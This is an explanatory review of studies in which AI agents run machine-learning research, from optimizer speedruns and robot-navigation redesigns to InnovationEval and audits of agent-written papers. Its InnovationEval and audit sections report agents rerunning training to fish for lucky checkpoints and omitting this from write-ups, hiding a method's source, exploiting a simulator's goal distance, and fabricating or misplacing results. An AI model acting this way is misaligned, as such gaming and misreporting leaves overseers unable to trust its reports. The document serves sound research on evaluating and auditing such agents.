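The percentage depends heavily on which options were available. The agents chose among six pretrained networks for turning video into features. One designed for video reached an average precision of 0.92 (a perfect score is 1), while two designed for still images reached 0.56 and 0.82. Adding a very poor option raises the share explained by architecture without making the agents more inventive. The five best systems all used the video network, and their scores differed by only 0.02. The analysis covers only the 1,337 experiments whose settings Li could fully recover.

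Li's comparison with random search is a better test of the agents. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random configurations, and after 100 the gap had halved. Random search also found the video network, as expected, since that network makes up a sixth of the options. However, the comparison is hard to interpret because Li elsewhere gives 0.9245 as the project's best score. The agents probably saved some time by avoiding bad options early, but this is a weaker claim than saying they discovered an architecture.

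The agents' instructions also affect the answer. Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* summarizes a test in which three coding agents, including autoresearch, mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered 9.3% of the progress that people had made on the same task. Karpathy got more varied edits in a second round by telling the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model quickly. Time to GPT-2 fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65, and some of the gain came from new code, including an extra skip connection, that no search over the 14 existing settings could have produced. But people had already been testing such ideas in modded-nanogpt, so the result is better evidence that the agent can adapt known techniques than that it can invent new ones.

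## Stacked edits by agents: the nanoGPT speedrun and robot navigation

Karpathy's result did not show which of the 20 kept edits mattered. Two projects from 2026 examined this question for similar stacks of edits. In one, agents combined optimizer tricks to train a small language model in fewer steps, and removing some of the tricks afterwards improved the result. In the other, agents redesigned robot-navigation systems, and in two of the designs a single edit accounted for nearly all of the gain.

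### The optimizer track

The nanoGPT speedrun is Keller Jordan's modded-nanogpt contest, where Karpathy's agent had looked for ideas. The optimizer track fixes the data and the 124-million-weight model, so contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a validation loss of 3.28, however long each step takes.

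A record must also clear a statistical threshold, so that nobody can win with a lucky seed. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes a version of this rule. The agent's recipe trains eight times, on seeds the agent can't change, and the average loss must be below 3.27859, which is

3.28 − 0.004/√8

Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at about one in a thousand. That implies that the margin is about three standard errors. The average of eight runs would then have a standard error of about 0.00046, and individual runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.0013 across seeds. The number of runs is fixed because agents in earlier experiments had abused their freedom to choose it. An agent that can check the average after every extra run, and stop once it passes the threshold, is more likely to pass by luck.

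The baseline's step count depends on its tuning and on the test it must pass. The reference version of Muon takes 3,500 steps. The public leaderboard accepted a tuned version at 3,250 steps, but that version needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. A recipe that takes 2,930 steps therefore saves 16% compared with the reference version, or 11% compared with the tuned version under the stricter test. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) ran agents on the same track and started them from a tuned baseline so that they couldn't get easy gains by fixing poor settings. It also retested the agents' chosen optimizer on two seeds that the search had not used.

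### Ten thousand runs and a round of pruning

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents worked on the track for about two weeks in the spring. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached 2,930 steps, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, reached 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents relied heavily on methods that human contestants had published. By August, a human contestant had claimed 2,600.

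Prime Intellect's archive, *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, contains 8,224 runs by Codex and 2,204 by Claude, so Claude got the better result with about a quarter as many runs. But the 20-step difference is weak evidence that Claude is the better researcher, because two attempts by the same model with the same tools in the August experiments ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The statistical threshold accounts for noise in a recipe's loss, but not for luck in finding the recipe.

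Both winning recipes combined many components. Claude's used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon, for the first 2,500 steps and Soap for some of the weight matrices. It also had several limits on the size of weights and updates, and a retuned schedule. Prime Intellect observed that the agents tended to add components, rarely tried removing any, and poorly understood how they interact. An agent that only compares each new edit with the best version so far never retests the older components.

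Leave-one-out tests did retest the stacked edits. These pruning rounds made up about 5% of all runs, or roughly 500. The most thorough round, on Claude's final recipe, improved the record by about 20 steps, a third of the 60-step lead over the human record, because some components had been making the recipe worse. Some of the 20 steps may have come from tuning rather than removal, since the agent could also readjust some hyperparameters during this round.

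A component that helps when an agent adds it can become unnecessary after later edits. In the August experiments, Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record after a new normalization step made them unnecessary. Those experiments covered 153 attempts by 18 models with no internet access, and Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result, 2,726 steps. The strongest agents repeated their ablations whenever they merged a new edit and returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that made the result worse alone but better together. A loop that keeps only individual improvements can't find such pairs.

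Prime Intellect considers this retesting one of the main reasons for the strong agents' success. Comparing models can't establish that, because Fable 5 differs from the weaker models in many other ways. The May pruning round is more direct evidence, since it changed one recipe and measured the result.

### Good ideas rejected too early

Agents also made the opposite mistake and discarded parts that might have helped. In the May runs, agents testing a new optimizer often tuned its special settings without first retuning the learning rate. Prime Intellect suspects that this led them to reject some promising ideas, and gives Shampoo and Soap in the first round of runs as an example. Wen and colleagues had found that Soap is sensitive to its learning rate. Soap later became part of both winning recipes, so the early rejection was probably a mistake, although using Soap for some of the weights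 is a different design from replacing Muon with it. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, when the current loss is a poor predictor of the final loss.

An agent can also mistake a bug for a bad idea. In August, Grok 4.5 gave up on row normalization twice because of scaling errors in its own code. Kimi K3 was more careful. When its version of Soap finished with a loss of 4.788, compared with about 3.309 for Muon, it built a toy problem in which the optimizer had to move a matrix to a known target using noisy gradients. After 400 steps, 79% of the original error remained with its Soap code, compared with less than 1% with SGD. The Soap code's updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, so they made hardly any progress.

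Kimi K3 traced the fault to Soap's running average of squared gradients. Soap keeps this average in a rotated coordinate system that it recalculates every few steps, and the code carried the old average over incorrectly. Restarting the average after each rotation brought the loss down to 3.571, but Kimi K3 still rejected Soap. Soap was among the fastest optimizers in Wen and colleagues' tests, so a loss 0.26 above Muon's probably means the code still had a bug or unsuitable settings.

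Kimi K3 also tested whether Muon succeeds because it evens out the strengths of an update's directions. Muon's usual shortcut leaves strengths between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 found coefficients that narrowed this range to 0.984–0.996 in the number format used for training. If the remaining unevenness were limiting Muon, the loss should have fallen, but it was 3.2890 with the new coefficients and 3.2868 with the standard ones. The difference is close to what a change of seed could produce, so it doesn't show that the more even update is worse, but the result makes a large benefit unlikely.

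### Which edit improved the navigation

In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents redesign systems that use a language model to control robots. The language model stayed fixed while the agents edited the program around it, including the prompts, the memory, the order of model calls and how the program describes what the robot sees. One of these systems, MapGPT, follows written directions through a simulated building.

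Opus 4.7 ran the search under three procedures. ADAS edits the latest version, AFlow can go back to an earlier one, and KDLoop keeps a written record of which ideas worked and which failed. Each procedure selected a design by the robot's success rate. Zhou and colleagues then froze the three designs for MapGPT and ran each three times on 216 held-out episodes. The paths were new, though some of the buildings may have been the same. The original system succeeded in 39.4% of the episodes, and the new designs in 44.4% (ADAS), 46.0% (AFlow) and 44.9% (KDLoop).

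To check whether chance could explain such a gain, they calculated the difference between the new and old designs on each episode. If the redesign had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so they randomly flipped the signs 20,000 times and counted how often the average was as large as the real one. For AFlow's design, this happened 0.7% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.9 to 11.4 points. The intervals for the other two designs also excluded zero.

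Next, they added individual edits to the original systems and tested each one on held-out episodes. The table also includes ExploreEQA, which explores a building to answer questions about it, and SmartWay, another system that follows directions. All figures are changes in percentage points, and the sums simply add these changes together.

| Design | Each edit alone | Sum | All edits together |
|---|---|---|---|
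| MapGPT, by KDLoop | +5.7, +0.3 | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| MapGPT, by AFlow | +5.2, −0.2, −3.6 | +1.4 | +6.6 |
| ExploreEQA, by KDLoop | +2.0, +1.7, +0.7, −0.6 | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| SmartWay, by ADAS | +1.0, −7.0 | −6.0 | −9.0 |

In both MapGPT designs, the successful edit made the program tolerate noise in its height measurements. AFlow's version does this by ignoring small differences in elevation and changes nothing else. KDLoop's version also rewrites the descriptions of directions, so its 5.7-point gain can't be credited to the tolerance alone, but AFlow's similar result suggests that the tolerance accounts for most of it. Gains of more than 5 points in two separate implementations are better evidence for the idea than the fact that it came up twice, which is weak evidence because the same model proposed both edits.

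The agents had not worked out which edits mattered. They could read a detailed log of every episode, but they mostly relied on the overall success rate and kept the useful edit along with the others. To test whether the agents read the logs at all, Zhou and colleagues removed some log entries from VoxPoser, a system that controls a robot arm, without affecting the score. ADAS and AFlow never detected the change, and KDLoop reported the missing entries only late in its search.

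The add-one tests identified an edit worth moving to other systems, and Zhou and colleagues used them to choose what to try on real robots. The tests are less helpful for deciding what to delete. AFlow's third edit, which adds tags to the record of past moves, lowered the score by 3.6 points when added alone. Yet the full design, which includes the tags, scored 1.4 points higher than the elevation edit alone. The tags may be harmless or even useful alongside the other edits. The 5.2-point gap between the full gain and the sum of the edits' separate effects could also be noise, since it is a little under twice its standard error, as estimated from the variation between runs. Removing the tags from the finished design would directly test whether they help there.

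Prime Intellect's pruning has the opposite limitation. It showed that some parts were slowing down the finished recipe, but it can't show which of the remaining parts would help if added to plain Muon.

### A gain that reversed on new episodes

ADAS's design for SmartWay scored 18.7% on 100 held-out episodes, compared with 27.7% for the original system. The 95% confidence interval for this 9-point loss runs from 3 to 15 points. On the 100 episodes ADAS used to select it, the design scored 36% at selection and averaged 33.7% over three reruns, which was still 4.0 points above the original.

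The reruns averaged out the randomness in the language model's answers, but not any luck in the choice of episodes. If the uncertainty on the search episodes was also about 6 points either way, a gain of 4.0 points was not clear evidence of an improvement. Picking the best of 20 attempts weakens that evidence further.

The add-one test attributes most of the loss to an edit that takes a vote among three samples from the model. The test could detect this harm only because Zhou and colleagues ran it on held-out episodes. An ablation on the search episodes would have divided up a gain of 4.0 points, and might well have attributed part of it to the vote. Ablation divides up whatever difference appears on the chosen episodes, even if that difference disappears on others.

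### Reading the distance to the goal

AFlow's best design for SmartWay relied on information that a robot in a real building would not have. It averaged 38.7% on the search episodes, 9.0 points above the original system, mainly because a "progress tracker" gave the planner the robot's distance from its goal. The tracker got this distance from the simulator's evaluator, which uses the goal's true location for scoring. The agents could not edit the simulator, but they could connect one of its outputs to the planner, and eleven of AFlow's versions used this signal.

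An ablation would probably have shown, correctly, that the tracker helped, because knowing the distance to the goal is a real advantage in the simulator. More seeds would have made the gain look more certain. Held-out episodes would probably not have exposed the problem either, because the evaluator supplies the true distance there too. To find the problem, someone had to check where the distance came from. Zhou and colleagues excluded the design from their held-out tests and from their claims about usable systems.

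However, inspecting the code would not have caught the fault in ADAS's design. Voting among several answers lowers performance by 7 points on new episodes, even though it is a sensible idea.

### Six more successes on real robots

Zhou and colleagues also tested three of the individual edits on two robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the wheeled Hello Robot Stretch 3, in a laboratory and a dining area. Each version of a system attempted 48 episodes. The original MapGPT succeeded in 18, and the version with KDLoop's elevation edit succeeded in 24. Five of the six extra successes came from the Stretch. The original ExploreEQA succeeded in 20 episodes, compared with 19 with one edit and 20 with another. This is unsurprising because its gains in simulation were also too uncertain to rule out chance.

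A real robot has no evaluator to read from, so this test excludes the kind of leak that AFlow exploited. It is also a harder test of whether the elevation edit works outside the simulator. But the sample is small, with 48 episodes for each version. The gain is 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +32 if the two sets of episodes are treated as independent. Zhou and colleagues call the result "directional evidence" in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they say without qualification that the edit improves success rates on real robots. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size would require about 240 episodes for each version, five times as many as they ran.

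## InnovationEval: agents asked to invent a training method

The speedrun agents relied heavily on already published methods. InnovationEval, built by the research group Epoch AI, tests whether agents can invent a method of their own. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two leading models achieved at most 15% of a human team's gain at equal training time. Both models also inflated their results by rerunning almost the same training several times, then left most of this out of the reports they wrote about their methods.

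### The method to match

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Under GRPO, every token in a failed program gets the same negative advantage, including the tokens that were fine. If all the answers in a group fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Yet a failed program often returns an error message that shows what went wrong.

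SDPO uses this message by having the model mark its own work. The model first answers the question. The script then puts the feedback into the prompt, which may be an error message or a correct answer from the same group, and computes how likely the same model now finds each token of its original answer. Hübotter and colleagues call the model with the feedback the self-teacher. The advantage of a possible next token *a* is

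Â = log[ π(*a* | *c*, *f*) / π(*a* | *c*) ]

where *c* is the question plus the answer so far, and *f* is the feedback. In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, the model writes one, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The self-teacher objects to the few tokens that make the range include *n* and has little to say about the rest. If the probability of such a token falls from 0.8 to 0.1 once the feedback is in the prompt, its advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1.

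On 131 contest programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% when trained with a tuned and modernized GRPO, averaged over three seeds. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct answer from the same group, SDPO scored 70.2% overall and GRPO scored 66.6%.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested which part of SDPO produced the gain. They averaged the advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same number, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so the feedback and the token-by-token marking both contribute. They also call it critical that the self-teacher improves during training, but their evidence for this is weaker. A self-teacher frozen at its starting weights reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 49.3% and 50.6% for two versions that updated it cautiously, with standard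 errors of up to 0.9 points. When the self-teacher was the current model, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged.

### From 35% to 15%

Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to each think of a new post-training method, implement it, run the experiments and beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had a generous budget of 3,000 GPU-hours. One of Hübotter and colleagues' science runs took about six hours on four GPUs, so the budget would cover about 125 runs of that size on the same hardware.

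The score is the agent's gain over the baseline as a share of SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method scored 35%, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the score fell to 15%. SDPO beat the baseline by 7.6 points on the programming problems, so 15% is about 1.1 points. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

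Comparing at equal time is fair here because Hübotter and colleagues also evaluated SDPO that way in their science experiments. Equal time also matters for the same reason as in the Muon comparisons.

Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed that it did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may partly explain the failure.

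### How a useless method acquired a gain

When the agents stopped making progress, they reran training with almost the same settings instead of trying another idea. Some reruns scored higher by chance, and the agents could then pick the best checkpoints and present their scores as the method's result. This is the selection effect from autoresearch, except that the agents could get another chance at a high score without making even a useless edit.

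The agents could have used the same runs to report an average and a spread, which would have shown little or no improvement. Picking a checkpoint isn't dishonest in itself. For their science results, Hübotter and colleagues report the highest accuracy each method reached within a time limit, but they applied that rule to both SDPO and GRPO. Rerunning only the new method gives it more chances at a high score than the baseline had.

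The write-ups then hid the source of the gain. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the metrics, while Sol did not mention them. Both described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect, so a reader would naturally conclude that the mechanisms had produced the reported scores. Both also barely acknowledged existing work, even where their reasoning showed that they had built on it.

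Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". That makes the problem harder to catch, since a reader could check every sentence about how the method works and find no error. The write-ups omitted how many times the agent had run the recipe and what happened to the score without the new mechanism. An ablation over several seeds would have shown the effect of removing the mechanism, but finding the number of runs requires the run logs, as with the papers in the next section.

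### What the agents knew

The transcripts show that both agents knew about noise. They recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, or raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They are more cautious about intent, and say it could be intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour. An agent might, for example, know that a number is inflated and still believe that the task rewards the highest number, though that would be a poor excuse for leaving the reruns out of the write-up. It might also clearly admit the problem at one point in a long transcript, then write a report that doesn't take it into account. The score needs the same correction in every case, so Epoch could exclude these gains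 without deciding which explanation was right.

### Models that had already read the paper

While Epoch was finishing the study, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Both models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Neither had to invent the method, so their runs tested whether an agent can implement an idea it already knows.

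Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its report or say that the method was based on earlier work, though it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". The gain was real, but the attribution was missing. As with the progress tracker in robot navigation, an ablation would not have exposed the problem, and someone had to recognize the method.

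Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, a working method it had in memory, but gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then claimed a different change as its main novelty and credited the gain to it, although this change contributed little to its score.

Neither model matched the original result, and Fable 5 still fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. SDPO's ablations suggest how an agent could get negative results from a method that works. An implementation that had the right formula but used the current model as self-teacher would reach at most 36.1%, below GRPO, which would make the method look like a bad idea. Kimi K3 may have made a similar mistake when it rejected Soap in the speedrun.

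### Two papers for their original authors to judge

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that have no number to improve, which a score like Epoch's requires. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

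The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing GPU machines that crashed, so the objections were to the research itself. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the contribution small and the writing almost impossible to follow.

The paper that got a 2 was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. David Africa, one of the original authors, wrote that the results seemed to come from "post hoc choices", made after seeing the data. The agent appeared to have hand-picked the five main traits it studied, and one of its measures may have been circular. The paper's main claim had already failed a controlled comparison during the run, in which the agent gave a rival way of steering the model the same training budget.

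The other question was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the argument "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's AI reviewer had made the same objection, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work. The agent had abandoned all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed course in the remaining 110.

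The agents usually handled criticism this way. In about fifteen rounds of review, the AI reviewer in their setup never recommended acceptance. It asked for better experiments, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Both agents had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

### Fishing in one test, negative results in the other

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents, which the main agent uses for smaller jobs, made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Before the experiment, seven of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results or search for statistical significance.

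The choice of model doesn't fully explain the contrast with InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had left its reruns out of the write-up for Epoch's test. This time Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. Agents may be more likely to fish for a good result when they have a score to beat than when they are writing a paper, where they can report a failure. But the two tests also differed in their instructions and tools, and one run of Sol on one question isn't enough to show which difference mattered.

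The count also depends on how reward hacking is defined. Kirgis and colleagues counted only papers that would trick a reviewer into accepting an attractive but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was also close to reward hacking. At the least, concluding that "no signal works" after six quick failures is as much an overclaim as reporting a gain found by rerunning.

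The human reviewers were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The AI reviewers had no such stake and raised many of the same criticisms, which supports the verdicts. But they rejected both papers, so they may reject every paper they review.

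### One target

InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, SDPO, so its percentages depend heavily on SDPO's gain, which varies a great deal. The table shows what an agent would score against three of Hübotter and colleagues' results if its invented method beat GRPO by 2 points. For each task, the table uses the better of their GRPO versions.

| Model and task | GRPO | SDPO | Score for a 2-point gain |
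|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 41.2% | 48.8% | 26% |
| Olmo3-7B, chemistry | 57.5% | 80.0% | 9% |
| Olmo3-7B, biology | 55.8% | 52.8% | undefined |

SDPO also does worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights, so an agent experimenting on small models could reject the idea for good reason.

The target was already a success, since people publish the methods that work. Many human projects with the same budget would also fail to beat GRPO. A result of 15% therefore compares the agents with a good outcome for human researchers, which may be far better than the typical one. The result is also weak evidence that Sol is a better researcher than Fable 5, because another target might suit a different model.

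The test also becomes outdated quickly. SDPO appeared in January 2026, and by October the newest models already contained knowledge of it, so Epoch needs an unpublished or very recent method for each generation. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test, and says current models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

The findings about the write-ups depend less on the target. Sol and Fable 5 reran their recipes and left most of this out of their write-ups, whatever a fair score for their methods would be. Estimating how often agents do this would take many more write-ups.

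## Audits of papers written by research agents

InnovationEval covered only a few write-ups. Larger audits have compared more than a hundred agent-written papers with the code, logs and result files behind them. Most of the papers misdescribed the work in some way, but the wrong numbers were usually real results that the agent had attributed to the wrong experiment.

### Early audits

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, edits and runs experiment code, and writes a paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested it with GPT-4o on a small program that predicts film ratings, with the goal of saving energy. Coding errors prevented the experiments for five of the twelve ideas from running. The other seven ideas became papers, at an average cost of $6, and four of those papers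 contained wrong or invented numbers.

One experiment concerned cross-validation, which splits the data into *k* parts and trains *k* times, testing on a different part each time. To save energy, the experiment would use only *e* of the parts. The system's plan was to try values of *e* from 2 to 5, but its code kept *e* at 2 throughout and never reran the ordinary procedure for comparison. The shortcut then appeared to beat the full procedure, although by design it can only save energy. Another paper cited a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of an energy-efficient algorithm, but did not address whether the difference was more than noise. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious flaws. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

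*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found more outright fabrication. It collected 201 research tasks, but its finding that about 80% of results were fabricated or invalid comes from only ten of them, all run by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 44% to 97%.

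Fabricated results often followed a technical failure, such as a crashed script or a missing software package. The agent generated plausible numbers instead of reporting the problem, even if its instructions forbade fabrication. Human reviewers, who mostly read only the papers, caught some of the fabrication. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. An automated judge that could read the code and logs caught more. Both audits tested models that are now far behind the best ones.

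### 135 papers on fifteen open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested nine newer agents on fifteen problems. Ten scientists, most with current or former posts at US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. The problems come from quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning, plus one each from computational imaging and colour science.

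Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a task description that listed every condition the new paper had to meet. It also had internet access, no time limit and, for the six problems that needed them, eight H200 GPUs. GPT-6 Astra then judged each paper on integrity (whether the paper honestly matches the recorded work), completeness, and whether the work met the scientist's standard. None of the 135 papers passed all three, and 21 passed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5, wrote none of them.

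A paper failed on integrity if it broke a single condition. Requiring only 90% of the conditions would raise the total from 21 to just 31, and the other six agents would still have none. The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. In 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data during development. Only two papers presented hard-coded values as computed results.

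Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started, and Fable 5 kept relying on it in later reviews.

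In 34 of the 64 submissions, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement and reported this instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol's new method for modelling materials beat the baseline on one split of the data, lost to it when fitted to all the data, and did worse on all three additional materials. Sol acknowledged these results and centered its paper on them. A paper can therefore fall short of the scientist's standard without being dishonest. No human team has attempted these problems under the same rules, and some of the goals may be out of reach, so the complete lack of successes is weaker evidence about the agents than the integrity results are.

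### Real numbers in the wrong place

An unsupported number may be invented, or it may be a real result from the wrong run. To distinguish the two, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, sampled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and compared each by hand with the agent's result files, which Lee and colleagues had released. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The annotators traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source.

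Therefore, 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers are misplaced. The share is 81% after correcting for how Alfaqeeh and colleagues drew the sample. The table shows four of the misplaced numbers.

| What the agent reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline's run |
| An average error over three seeds | A single seed |
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation of a different ablation run |
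| An overhead of 1.57 times for a quantum circuit | A line recording a running time of 1.57 seconds |

The first two mistakes would be especially damaging in a report on a design change. The comparison is meaningless if the baseline's score is reported as the new method's, and when a single run is reported as an average, the reader can't tell how much of the gain is seed noise.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat fabrication as intentional and misattribution as a record-keeping problem. The files can't fully support that distinction. An agent that reports one seed's score as an average may have copied the wrong line or picked the best score. A missing source doesn't prove that the agent invented a value, since it may have computed the value without saving it or quoted it from another paper.

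The sample also contained only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, so it left out false claims the judge had found such as ten seeds when the agent ran nine, or 400 training epochs when the logs show 320. False claims of completed work are closer to fabrication than a misplaced decimal, and the judge found them in half of all the papers. The evidence therefore shows that most unsupported measurements in these papers were not invented, but it does not show that most false statements were honest mistakes.

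### Tracing a number to its run

The simplest automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported number. In the two samples Alfaqeeh and colleagues used, 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this check. Result files contain so many values that almost any number will match one. When the researchers altered the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values also matched an entry.

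Their own checker looks at the words around a number as well as its value:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It ignores bulk data, and also code and prose, because a number that the agent typed into its notes is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
2. It compares words. Let *C* be the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and *E* the set of words in the entry's label, line and file name. The score is

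   |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

If *C* has nine words, *E* has six and they share four, the two sets contain eleven different words and the score is 4/√99, or 0.40. The best entry must score at least 0.12.
3. It repeats the search for ten false values close to the reported one. The true value must score higher than all ten, which guards against a chance match in a file full of similar numbers.

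In one paper, an agent reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The checker found two matching entries, and the better one, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a value of 0.87487, scored 0.38. None of the false values (0.8747, 0.8751 and so on) scored as high, so the checker certified the number. In a second case, the agent reported a result of 0.1000 for a model component. That value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a training setting that scored only 0.11. The checker did not certify the number, and the human annotators also concluded that it came from the wrong source.

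Annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper, but failing to certify a number is not evidence against it. In the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held back for final testing, 19 of the 31 uncertified results were traceable. They also gave a language model the same evidence as the annotators. The model accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. When both methods accepted a number in the final comparison, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases.

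A certified number comes from the right result, but the experiment behind it may still be flawed. The checker would also accept the best score from a series of undisclosed reruns, as in InnovationEval, because that score belongs to the run the agent describes.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, arguing that the checker finds traceable numbers equally well whoever wrote the paper. But it finds only about a third of traceable numbers overall, and it must find at least 70% of Astra's if its precision on Astra's papers is also about 92%. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from how agents label their files. Clear labels are still useful, because they let a reader check the numbers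 faster.

The same uncertainty affects Claude Opus 5.5. The judge rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three numerical criteria to each paper, so it may have checked the headline results and missed problems elsewhere. The labels in Opus 5.5's files may also have been harder to match.

### A second judge

The count of 21 honest papers depends on which model grades them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and criteria. Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Their verdicts differed on eight papers, seven of which Opus 5.5 passed.

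Astra graded its own papers along with the other agents' papers, and it gave its own the best integrity record. Bias toward its own papers is somewhat less of a concern because Opus 5.5 ranked the groups of agents in the same order, finding failures on 1.3% of the integrity criteria for OpenAI's agents, 8.1% for Anthropic's and 23.9% for the open-weight ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues consider the disagreement between the judges real rather than noise, because each judge was highly consistent when it regraded a paper. But they had Opus 5.5 grade only four of the 30 papers more than once. Lee and colleagues had both judges grade 52 papers four times each. Opus 5.5 reached the same integrity verdict all four times for only 69% of the papers, compared with 87% for Astra. Some of the eight disagreements may therefore be noise.

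Human judgments don't settle which judge is right. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists who set the problems to read some of the papers, but not to check them against the logs. The automated judge matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not review the criteria on which the two judges disagreed, so the true pass rate could be closer to either judge's figure.

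### An explanation that the agent's own table contradicts

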